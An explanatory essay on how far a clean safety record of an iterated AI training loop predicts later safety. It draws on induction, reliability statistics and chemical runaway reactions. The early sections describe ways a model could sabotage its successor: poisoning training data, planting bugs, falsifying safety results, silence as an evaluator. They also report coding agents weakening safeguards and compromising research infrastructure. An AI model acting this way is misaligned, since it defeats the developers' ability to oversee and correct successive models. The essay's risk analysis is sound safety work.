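# How much early good behavior of an iterated training loop predicts later safety

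## What an iterated training loop is and what its early record shows

In an iterated training loop, each AI model helps produce the data, code, feedback or tests that shape its successor. One pass from one model to the next is called a round. The large AI companies already work partly in this way. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people. The loop matters for safety because a fault in one model can pass into the next, and because people do less of the work with each round and so see less of it.

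Suppose a training loop has a clean record after ten rounds, meaning that every model passed its safety tests and nobody observed a failure. How confident the developer should be about the twentieth round depends on what sort of process produced the first ten. If every round repeats the same procedure under the same conditions, the first ten are a small sample from a fixed process that will also produce the twentieth. If the procedure or the conditions keep changing, the first ten may be a sample from a process that no longer exists. Some chemical reactors and lakes stay stable for a long time and then go through a transition, a change that is large and fast compared with what came before, while others never do.

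### One round, step by step

A round begins with the current model at work inside the company that trained it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) lists the steps to a better model: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, watch the training for bugs and unsafe behavior, and add the ideas that worked to a core training run. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, now do some of this work in every phase of research that OpenAI tracks, though high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of their output. The company then trains the successor, evaluates it and puts it to work writing code for the model after it.

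The current model can influence its successor in several ways. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model with bad goals could exploit them. It could embed dangerous knowledge or goals in the training data it writes, put bugs into code, or falsify the results of safety experiments. It could also corrupt feedback by failing to report harmful behavior when it acts as the evaluator in Constitutional AI, a training method in which AI models evaluate other AI systems. These are examples of sabotage, but a model can pass on ordinary mistakes in the same ways. For instance, an evaluator may fail to report harmful behavior that it doesn't recognize.

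Tests are another route, but they change what people know about the successor, whereas data, code and feedback change the successor itself. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase before they merge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This improves safety, but it also makes one model a gatekeeper for the code used to build the next. As an example of how this can go wrong, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an incident report of 20 October in which OpenAI said that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

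### State, update and score

A little notation makes the problem easier to take apart. Write x_n for the hidden state after round n: everything the next round inherits. That includes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but also the codebase, the stored data and the tests, so a flaw can survive the replacement of the model that caused it. Nobody can read x_n in full. A round turns it into the next state:

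x_(n+1) = F_n(x_n)

Here F_n is the update, the whole procedure of round n, including whatever people decide along the way. The developer sees only a score,

y_n = h(x_n)

where h stands for the measurement. The score might be a benchmark result or the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. It might also be the training loss, the error that training reduces. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave little probability to the words that actually came next. A falling loss means better prediction. It is at most indirect evidence about what the model will do when someone gives it tools and a goal.

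Feedback, in the engineering sense, means that the output of a process returns as part of its input, and an iterated training loop is feedback by construction. Feedback can hold a system in place or drive it away. A stable state is a state s that the update leaves alone, F(s) = s, and to which the system returns after a small push. Let d_n be the distance from s after round n. For small distances, and with the state simplified to a single number,

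d_(n+1) ≈ g · d_n, and therefore d_n ≈ g^n · d_0

The factor g is the loop gain. When it lies between 0 and 1 deviations fade, and when it is above 1 they grow.

In a hypothetical case, a model flatters its users slightly more than its developers intended. If each round of training removes a fifth of the excess, g is 0.8 and about 11% of the excess remains after ten rounds. But suppose the model also rates its successor's answers and, because of its own tendency to flatter, prefers flattering ones, so that g is 1.2. The excess is then about six times its starting level after ten rounds and about 38 times after twenty. If the tests detect flattery only once the excess reaches ten times its starting level, the model passes for twelve rounds and fails at the thirteenth, even though the training procedure never changed.

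Anthropic describes the same possibility, writing that the rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behavior that departs from what their developers intended, "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood. Experiments on models trained on their own output provide some evidence about whether g is above 1 for any safety-relevant trait.

### Three ways a smooth score can mislead

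Inferring from y_1 through y_10 that the twentieth round will be safe assumes that the update stays much the same, that the state is not close to a point where the same update gives very different results, and that the measurement captures what matters. Each assumption can fail while the score stays smooth.

The update rule F can change between rounds. Clymer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of runaway improvement, both of which they call speculative. In recursive learning, a model learns through a fixed mechanism, for example by generating training data, training on it and getting better at generating more. F is then the same in every round, so early rounds are at least evidence about the rule that applies later. In recursive software R&D, the agents improve the algorithms themselves, so the state x_n helps determine the next F. Ten rounds under the old procedures are then evidence about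 the new one only to the extent that the two are similar. Even a change for the better, such as a developer tightening its safeguards after an accident, alters F and makes the older record a poorer guide.

The state can approach a threshold while the rule stays fixed. Consider the rule "square the number", x_(n+1) = x_n². Starting from 0.9, it gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and so on toward zero. Starting from 1.1, it gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59, 21.1. The boundary is at exactly 1, but someone who saw only the first sequence and didn't know the rule would have no reason to suspect a boundary. That sequence moves away from the boundary, whereas a training loop can move toward one, because x_n includes the model's capability, which developers deliberately raise. For example, breaking out of a sealed test environment takes a certain level of skill. Below that level, every round looks fine, whatever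 the model would do above it.

A score can also leave out what matters. A measurement reduces an enormous state to a few numbers, so very different states can get the same score. In the flattery case, the tests were too coarse to detect a deviation that was there from the start. Scores also stay flat once they reach a benchmark's maximum, however much the model changes. Anthropic recounts that models went from low single digits to near the maximum on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, in two years. METR, an independent group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had reported for METR that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were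 also getting harder to measure.

In a real loop, h is also not fixed. If models write and grade the tests, the score is h_n(x_n), and the models being measured help determine how they are measured. In one useful check on this, Anthropic took 129 moments when a human researcher had gone off on a detour, asked Claude models for a better next step, and had another Claude model judge the answers. The judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it was not simply favoring answers from models. The check cannot rule out a blind spot shared by the judge and the models it judged, and each new judge would need its own check.

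### How far real loops had closed by late 2026

Among the published figures, Anthropic's show the most abrupt change. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Claude agents also ran a safety research project, from hypothesis to result, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the gap they closed between poor supervision and training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result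 did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday; before June, the ratio had been below one. OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. According to EconoTimes, the report found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise does not measure gains in ability alone.

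Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave a more restrained account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are being automated while humans remain involved. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, since AI help might be keeping progress on its old trend, and weeks had passed between them. But they show how loosely people use the term "recursive self-improvement".

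Clymer and colleagues offer a sharper threshold. They count AI agents as automating most of a laboratory's research and engineering once removing the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. Nobody has run that experiment, but two staff surveys come close. In March 2026 the median of 130 Anthropic researchers estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Taken at face value, that puts Anthropic past the threshold, since losing three quarters of output is worse than losing half the staff. Anthropic thinks the true effect was somewhat smaller. OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents, which is just short of the threshold. These are guesses by enthusiastic users and deserve only modest weight, but they put both companies near the threshold rather than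 far below it.

People still make the top-level decisions. At OpenAI they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report had needed at least one intervention. Human judgment has therefore been part of F_n in every round so far, and is part of the reason those rounds went as they did. It is also the part under the most pressure. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, which gives a company racing its competitors an obvious reason to do less of it.

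The actual record isn't clean either. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and restored the service under tighter restrictions. Developers therefore face a harder case than the opening question's ten rounds without trouble.

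### What "safe so far" can mean

Someone who calls a loop safe so far may mean that nobody has seen a failure, that the tendency to fail has been low, or, most boldly, that it will stay low. To distinguish these claims, let p_n be the chance that round n produces a model that fails seriously.

Whether anyone has seen a failure depends on both y_1 through y_10 and how hard people looked. People may have seen no failures because the tests were poor. At OpenAI, nobody would have seen that particular failure between the compromise of its infrastructure and the discovery.

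The claim that the tendency has been low is about p_1 through p_10. The scores support this claim only if the tests would probably have caught a failure and there were enough rounds for the absence of failures to be informative. Ten rounds is not many, and counting failures alone gives a loose bound.

The claim that the tendency will stay low is about p_11 onward, which the scores don't cover. Even perfect knowledge of the first ten chances would not determine the next ten if the procedure changes or a threshold lies ahead. Support for the claim has to come from knowledge of the mechanism. A developer could hold the procedure fixed for several rounds, so that the record describes the process still in use. The developer could also plant a small, known fault in one model and measure whether it shrinks or grows in the successors, which would give a rough estimate of the loop gain for that fault.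 In the flattery case, such an experiment, with a fine enough measure, could have revealed the gain of 1.2 within two or three rounds, long before the ordinary tests failed at the thirteenth.

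## What a run of safe rounds proves by counting alone

Inferring from ten safe rounds that later ones will be safe requires good tests and a procedure that doesn't change. The outcome of one round must also not affect the odds in the next, and nobody can have chosen this loop, or this stretch of it, because it looked clean. Finally, the inference needs a starting opinion about how common failures are, even if it is only that nobody knows. If all of this holds, a count of safe rounds gives exact answers, though they are weaker than most people would guess.

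### If every round is alike

Suppose the chance of a serious failure is the same number, p, in every round. The chance of n safe rounds in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To turn a clean record into a limit on p, find the failure rate at which that record would be only 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate per round that a run of clean rounds cannot rule out with 95% confidence. After ten clean rounds, it is 26%. A loop that fails in one round out of five, on average, would still produce ten clean rounds about 11% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean rounds.

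The bound gives no probability for the next round. The rule of succession, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, does. Write q = 1 − p for the chance that a round is safe, and suppose that before the first round every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n safe rounds, each value deserves weight in proportion to q^n, the probability it gave to that record. Averaging q with these weights gives

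P(next round safe) = ∫ q^(n+1) dq / ∫ q^n dq = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After ten safe rounds the eleventh is safe with probability 11/12, or 0.92. The same method gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) for the next m rounds all being safe. For ten more rounds that is 11/21, or 0.52, hardly better than a coin toss. A developer who wants 95% confidence in the next ten rounds needs a clean record of 189.

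These figures depend on the equal starting weights. Laplace warns in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that counting cases works only if the cases are equally possible, and he calls judging their possibilities one of the most delicate points of the theory. Equal weights imply a 50% chance that the first round fails, which is too pessimistic for a careful laboratory. More optimistic weights lower the estimated chance of failure, but part of that improvement comes from the optimistic assumption, which needs its own evidence.

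### If a threshold lies ahead

Suppose instead that rounds are not alike, and that there is a 50% chance the loop has a threshold, equally likely to be at any round from 1 to 20. Every round before the threshold is safe, and the round that reaches it fails. If there is no threshold, every round is safe. Before the loop starts, each of the 20 rounds then has a 2.5% chance of being the one that fails.

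Ten clean rounds eliminate half of the possible locations. This leaves 25 percentage points of probability for a threshold in rounds 11 to 20 and 50 for no threshold, so the chance that a threshold still lies ahead falls from one half to 25/75, or one third. But the chance that it lies at the next round rises from 2.5% to 2.5/75, or 3.3%, because each clean round removes one location and spreads its probability over the remaining possibilities, including the next round.

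| Clean rounds so far | Risk in next round, Laplace's rule | Risk in next round, threshold case | Risk that a threshold still lies ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | 2.9% | 43% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 3.3% | 33% |
| 15 | 5.9% | 4.0% | 20% |
| 19 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Each safe round lowers the estimated risk of the next one under Laplace's rule but raises it in the threshold case, up to round 20.

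Ten clean rounds provide no evidence of later safety if the developer knows that any threshold must lie beyond round 10, perhaps because earlier models are too weak to break out of their test environment. Each round from 11 to 20 then has a 5% chance at the start of being the threshold, for a total risk of 50%. The first ten rounds are certain to be clean whether the threshold is at one of those later rounds or doesn't exist, so the risk is still 50% after them. Similarly, a chemical reactor's long record of successful batches provides little evidence about what will happen when its operators first run it hotter.

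The 50% in this example is an assumption, and we can't derive it from a clean record. An alarm's usefulness also depends on a starting probability, so it is limited when transitions are rare.

### Why the past is evidence at all

David Hume raised the underlying problem in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that every inference from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from past successes already assumes it. Hume thought that people make such inferences out of habit, and he didn't expect them to stop. The same problem arises when someone points to other training loops that stayed safe for twenty rounds, because we would still need a reason to think this loop will resemble them.

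Russell (1912), in *The Problems of Philosophy*, describes a chicken whose farmer feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. By Laplace's rule, a chicken that has eaten on 100 mornings out of 100 should be 99% sure of the next meal, and its confidence is highest on the morning it dies. Russell comments that the chicken could have used "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature". The farmer did behave uniformly, since farmers fatten chickens to eat them. That regularity explains both the feeding and the killing, but the chicken could not have discovered it by counting meals.

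*How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* mentions several replies to Hume, including the view that reasoning from experience is part of what being reasonable means. Someone who accepts this reply still has to decide which regularity to extend, a problem Nelson Goodman took up in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the same observations support contradictory predictions about the emeralds examined afterwards. Goodman answered that people may project terms that have a long history of successful projection, as "green" has and "grue" hasn't.

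Ten clean rounds of a training loop fit "models from this loop are safe" and "models from this loop are safe as long as they are too weak to do harm" equally well. The second description is quite natural, unlike "grue", which a philosopher invented for an argument about emeralds. Many things are harmless only because they are weak, so Goodman's test doesn't dismiss this description the way it dismisses "grue". The two descriptions imply different behavior only when a model is strong enough to do harm.

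### How far testing can reach

Engineers faced the counting problem when they began using software to control aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a development method that has succeeded on all n of its projects so far, a case very close to a training loop. They used (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that the next project succeeds, and concluded that with the usual small n there is a significant chance it will not. They also thought their assumptions were probably too generous, because projects are rarely similar enough to count as repetitions.

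The same limit applies to a single program running over time. If we know almost nothing about a program beforehand and it has run for t₀ hours without failure, its probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t = t₀, so someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates how long a test would run, on average, before the first failure if the failure probability were one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. It would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate. The paper notes that a changing rate would need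 even more testing, since testers would have to measure it separately at each point in time.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't make long test runs unnecessary either. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which reaching a given average time between failures took 22 times that long in testing at first, and 70 times as long later in debugging. Testing tends to find the faults that often cause failures first, which leaves the ones that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

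Counting tasks instead of rounds gives much better evidence. A model can carry out a million tasks in a single round, and if none of them ends in a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three per million. But that bound applies to one model doing one mix of tasks. It is weak evidence about the successor, which has different weights and probably harder work. Even for the same model, a rate of three per million would mean about 300 serious failures over the next hundred million tasks.

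Another reply is to stack safeguards, so that harm requires several of them to fail together. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli show that this multiplication can be badly wrong. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate is once in ten million hours, testers will most likely see no joint failure in 100 years, and won't discover that their estimate is a thousand times too low. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of the same program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. AI models that descend from one another and review each other's work seem, if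 anything, more likely to share their mistakes.

### Adding what people knew beforehand

If tests alone can't justify much confidence, some of it has to come from what people knew before testing. Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere developed conservative Bayesian inference so that assessors can add such knowledge without assuming more than they know. The assessor states only a few beliefs that seem defensible. The result is the most pessimistic conclusion that follows from any full set of starting probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

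In the version that *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses for self-driving vehicles, the assessor states only one number, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. To be 95% sure of a future clean period as long as the past one, the assessor must have started with 82% confidence in a faultless system. The required starting confidence rises to 92% for a future period five times as long as the past one, and to 95% for one a hundred times as long, in which case the clean record adds almost nothing.

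Aviation already extends trust in a similar way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness (2014)* argues that a newly certified aircraft type needs enough evidence only for, say, its first six months in a small fleet. Safe operation in those months then supports confidence in the next six, with more aircraft. For a training loop, this would mean authorizing one round at a time instead of twenty. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft's design stays the same over those months, while each new round replaces the model.

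Assuming a constant failure rate can make a loop look safer than it is. Suppose an assessor is 50% sure that a loop has no fault and believes that any fault would cause failures at a constant rate. After ten clean rounds, the chance that the next ten are safe is at least 83%, the figure for the least favorable rate (about 8% per round). The threshold example also began with a 50% chance that nothing was wrong and had the same clean record, but the chance was only 67%, or 50% if the threshold was known to lie beyond round 10. The 83% is therefore a conservative estimate only if the failure rate stays constant. Bishop and colleagues say their model is certain to hold only if neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes.

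*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much a safety record still counts after conditions change. Its example is a self-driving vehicle that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer traffic. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Past a certain point, more winter driving hardly helps, because the remaining doubt is about summer. The vehicle stays the same throughout, whereas a training loop changes the system in every round, and people want to know whether each new version is no worse than the last.

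Even when everyone is certain that the new model is no worse than the old one, it is optimistic to start from their beliefs about the old model and update on the new model's tests, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. In a made-up example, the old model was equally likely to be perfect or to fail half of its tasks, and the new one is equally likely to be perfect or to fail a tenth of them. The new model is certainly better. But ten clean tasks almost rule out a failure rate of one half, while leaving a rate of one tenth quite believable. Someone who reuses the old beliefs therefore puts the chance of failure on the next task at 0.05%, when the right answer is 2.6%. Because rarer faults are harder to find, a developer who trains away most of the bad behavior that the tests detect should expect a clean test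 to be weaker evidence of safety than it was before.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a log which counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. For a monitor in a training loop, a false alarm is a very different error from a missed act of sabotage, and a single total for both doesn't show which occurred.

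### What knowledge of the mechanism has to contain

Laplace saw that counting isn't the only source of confidence. On freeCodeCamp, Gleeson recounts Laplace's example of the sun, which had risen on 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years and so had a chance of 1,826,214 in 1,826,215 of rising the next day. Laplace added that this is unreasonably low for someone who understands why the sun rises. An astronomer has the same count of sunrises as anyone else, but also knows what would have to go wrong for the sun not to rise.

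This is a good reply to pessimism about short records. For a training loop, such knowledge would have to identify what makes a model fail and a measurable quantity that drives the failure. In the earlier flattery case, that quantity was the loop gain. A developer who had measured a gain of 0.8 could predict that about 1% of the original excess would remain after twenty rounds, regardless of how many rounds had passed their tests.

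The developer would also have to know the range in which the relation holds and how close the loop is to the edge of that range. Mechanical engineers often know this, so they can test a part under a heavier load than it will meet in use and infer that it will cope with a normal one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this inference requires an identifiable stress and behavior that changes smoothly with it, and that software usually has neither, because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events. In a training loop, capability is the obvious candidate for the stress, but developers keep raising it, so they have to predict safety at higher levels of capability than the record covers.

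The relation must also still hold after the loop changes its own training procedure. Small changes help because people can analyze each one. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain onto another, and that after many repairs some large programs reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

Any such account may be wrong, and that possibility soon dominates the risk. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suppose that assessors are 99% sure of a failure probability of at most one in a billion, and that if they are mistaken it could be one in a thousand. The risk they should accept as an upper bound is then

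0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or about ten thousand times the claimed figure. A more impressive claim than one in a billion would barely change the result, whereas a smaller chance of being mistaken would. For a loop, suppose that after ten clean rounds a developer gives a 90% chance to an account on which the next ten carry a 0.1% risk, and falls back on Laplace's 48% if the account is wrong. The total risk is about 5%. That is a tenth of what counting alone gives, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the account is mistaken.

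### Loops that failed early

Developers stop loops that go wrong, so the loops still running tend to have clean records. Imagine 100 loops that each have a 10% chance of failing in every round. After ten rounds, about 35 are left, and each still has a 10% chance of failing in the next round. An outsider who sees one of the 35 can't tell from its record that it was just lucky. Lucky runs can also be fairly likely, since a system that fails ten times as often as its target allows still has about a 37% chance of running without failure for a tenth of the target's average time between failures.

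Laplace's rule already allows for luck, which is why it gives 0.92 and not 1 after ten safe rounds. Stopping failed loops doesn't by itself invalidate the rule, but leaving them out of the count causes an error. Suppose a company starts eight loops with the same recipe. Seven fail, after 14 safe rounds between them, and one reaches ten safe rounds. If we count only the surviving loop, the rule gives a risk of 8% for its next round. All eight loops together had 24 safe rounds out of 31, so the general form of the rule, (safe rounds + 1)/(all rounds + 2), gives a 76% chance of a safe round, or a risk of 24%. If the recipes differed, the right answer is somewhere between 8% and 24%, but nobody can estimate it without knowing about the seven failed loops.

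The choice of a starting date can have the same effect. OpenAI's training service resumed under tighter restrictions after the July compromise, and a record that begins at the restart leaves out the failure that led to those restrictions. It is fair to begin there because the procedure changed, but then the count of clean rounds also restarts from zero, and only rounds run under the new safeguards count toward it.

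Selection can also happen inside a single round, when developers discard a model that fails its safety tests and train another until one passes. The record of accepted models then shows no failures, however many attempts were discarded. Say that 10% of attempts produce a dangerous model and that the tests catch nine out of ten of those. About 1% of the models that pass are dangerous. If the share of dangerous attempts later rises to 50%, about 9% of the passing models are dangerous, but the record still shows no failures. Developers could detect the change if they also counted the discarded attempts, because the share of models that pass on the first try would fall from 91% to 55%.

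## Runaway chemical reactions: why the quiet period says little

Many industrial reactions release heat, and heat makes them go faster. Normally a cooling system removes the heat and the batch finishes safely. In a thermal runaway, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it, so the temperature climbs, the reaction speeds up further, and the vessel may burst. *On the divergence criterion for runaway detection* (Copelli, Torretta and colleagues) cites a 1991 estimate of more than 100 runaways a year in a typical European country, few of which hurt anyone.

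Chemical reactors are a good case for testing how well a clean record predicts later safety, because the mechanism of a runaway reaction is simple enough to write in one line.

### Heat production against cooling

The Soviet chemist Nikolay Semenov published the basic theory in 1928. He assumed that the vessel is stirred so well that its contents have a single temperature T, and that the coolant stays at a fixed temperature T₀. Cooling removes heat at a rate K(T − T₀), where K is the heat removed per second for each degree of difference, so a vessel 20 degrees above its coolant loses heat twice as fast as one 10 degrees above.

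Heat production rises much more steeply. Reaction rates follow the Arrhenius law, which makes them proportional to e^(−E/RT), where E is the activation energy of the reaction and R is the gas constant. For modest warming this is close to a plain exponential. If the reaction produces heat at a rate P₀ when T = T₀, then at other temperatures it produces about P₀e^θ, where

θ = E(T − T₀)/(RT₀²)

Warming by one unit of θ therefore makes the reaction about 2.7 times as fast. For an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol and coolant at 350 K (77 °C), one unit is 8.314 × 350²/100,000, or 10.2 K.

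Now measure time τ in cooling times, where one cooling time is how long the vessel would take to lose 63% of its excess temperature if the reaction stopped. The heat balance becomes

dθ/dτ = ψe^θ − θ

with ψ = (P₀/K) · E/(RT₀²). The number ψ (psi) compares heat production with cooling.

The temperature holds steady when heat production equals cooling, which means ψ = θe^(−θ). The right-hand side rises from zero to a maximum of 1/e, about 0.368, at θ = 1, and then falls. So there are two steady temperatures if ψ is below 0.368. If ψ is above 0.368, there is no steady temperature and the reaction must run away.

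Only the lower of the two steady temperatures is stable. A small deviation d from a steady state changes at the rate (ψe^θ − 1)d, which equals (θ − 1)d because ψe^θ = θ there. The deviation therefore shrinks if θ is below 1 and grows if θ is above 1. This limits the largest stable temperature rise to one unit of θ, or about 10 K in the example, even if the ingredients hold enough energy to heat themselves by hundreds of degrees. *Thermal explosion characteristics of a gelled hypergolic droplet* (2024) finds a similar limit, with the same stable and unstable branches, for a drop of rocket fuel that reacts at its surface.

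In the earlier flattery example, the loop gain was a fixed number, so a developer could measure it once. Here the gain depends on the temperature, so the same vessel damps a small disturbance but amplifies a large one.

### Two batches that start alike

Take two batches that differ only in ψ. One has ψ = 0.36, just below the critical value, and the other has ψ = 0.38, just above it. A 5% loss of cooling would account for the difference, as would coolant that is 0.6 K warmer. Integrating the equation numerically from θ = 0, with 10.2 K to the unit, gives these temperature rises:

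| Cooling times elapsed | Rise at ψ = 0.36 | Rise at ψ = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 K | 2.9 K |
| 2 | 4.4 K | 4.7 K |
| 3 | 5.4 K | 5.9 K |
| 5 | 6.6 K | 7.5 K |
| 10 | 7.7 K | 9.5 K |
| 15 | 8.0 K | 11.3 K |
| 20 | 8.1 K | 16.6 K |
| 21.5 | 8.2 K | explosion |

The batch at 0.36 settles at θ = 0.81, about 8.2 K above the coolant. The batch at 0.38 seems to be settling too, because its warming slows for almost 11 cooling times, from 3.9 K per cooling time to 0.33 K. It spends about ten cooling times between θ = 0.8 and θ = 1.2. It runs away two cooling times after it reaches 15 K above the coolant.

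The initial rate of warming is proportional to ψ, so it differs by 5.6% between the batches. Someone who knew the equation, the activation energy and the cooling rate to within a percent or two could use this to tell the batches apart almost at once. But an observer who only knew what normal batches look like would have to notice a difference of half a degree after three cooling times, which ordinary variation between batches could easily hide.

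The quiet stretch before the explosion is the induction period. To see what sets its length, let ε be the fraction by which ψ exceeds the critical value, and let x be the distance in θ from the point where warming is slowest. Near that point the rate of warming is about ε + x²/2, so the time to get through is

∫ dx/(ε + x²/2) = π√(2/ε)

where the integral runs over all x. A quarter of the excess means twice the delay. The formula runs about three cooling times too long, because a real batch starts at θ = 0 and not infinitely far back. Numerically, the delay is 21.5 cooling times at ψ = 0.38, which is 3.3% above critical, 41 at 1% and 137 at 0.1%. Among batches that will explode, those closest to the safe side stay quiet longest, so a long quiet period is poor evidence that a batch isn't one of them.

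Semenov's equation does not account for the reaction using up its ingredients. Over 137 cooling times, a real batch might use up enough of them that it never explodes. The real boundary is therefore somewhat above 0.368, and very long delays are less common than the equation implies. The equation also does not cover disturbances near the boundary, where recovery becomes slow, an effect known as critical slowing down.

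### Why size matters

Heat production grows with the volume of the mixture, but cooling through the walls grows only with their area. If every length of a vessel doubles, the mixture produces eight times the heat and the wall area is four times as large, so ψ doubles. This is why a reaction that needs no added cooling in a flask can run away in a tank.

In the 1930s another Soviet scientist, David Frank-Kamenetskii, worked out the opposite extreme, an unstirred mixture in which heat reaches the walls only by conduction. In his theory, the reaction runs away when a number that grows with the square of the vessel's size passes a critical value, so scaling up is even riskier without stirring. The critical value depends on the vessel's shape, and *Thermo-kinetic explosions* (2020) gives it as 3.32 for a sphere, 2.00 for a cylinder and 0.88 for the space between parallel plates. Most real vessels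 lie between the two extremes.

A plant can also approach the boundary without changing its recipe or size. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' training slides, *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, point out that deposits in a cooling system reduce heat transfer and can move a reactor to its critical point. Each batch then looks much like the last, even as the reactor gets closer to that point.

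### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a gasoline additive. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the company's destruction. Its report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), is an unusually detailed account of a process that had worked many times before it failed.

One of T2's owners, a chemist, ran about 110 test batches in a one-liter reactor in 2000 and 2001 and saw no extreme heating. T2 then bought a used 2,450-gallon reactor, roughly 9,300 times the volume. If the two reactors had the same shape, the larger one would produce about 21 times as much heat per unit of wall area. The small reactor had needed occasional heating and no cooling, but the large one needed cooling during the step in which it later exploded.

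T2 made its first full-scale batch in January 2004. Three of the first ten batches heated up unexpectedly, and the reaction in Batch 5 ran away. T2 changed the recipe each time instead of repeating a batch to find the cause. After Batch 11, the other owner, a chemical engineer, told investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, starting with Batch 42, T2 made its batches a third larger, and CSB found no record that T2 analyzed the chemistry or the process any further. By December 2007 the company was making three batches a week.

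On 19 December 2007 the plant was making Batch 175. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. The dead included the chemical engineer, who had come back to help.

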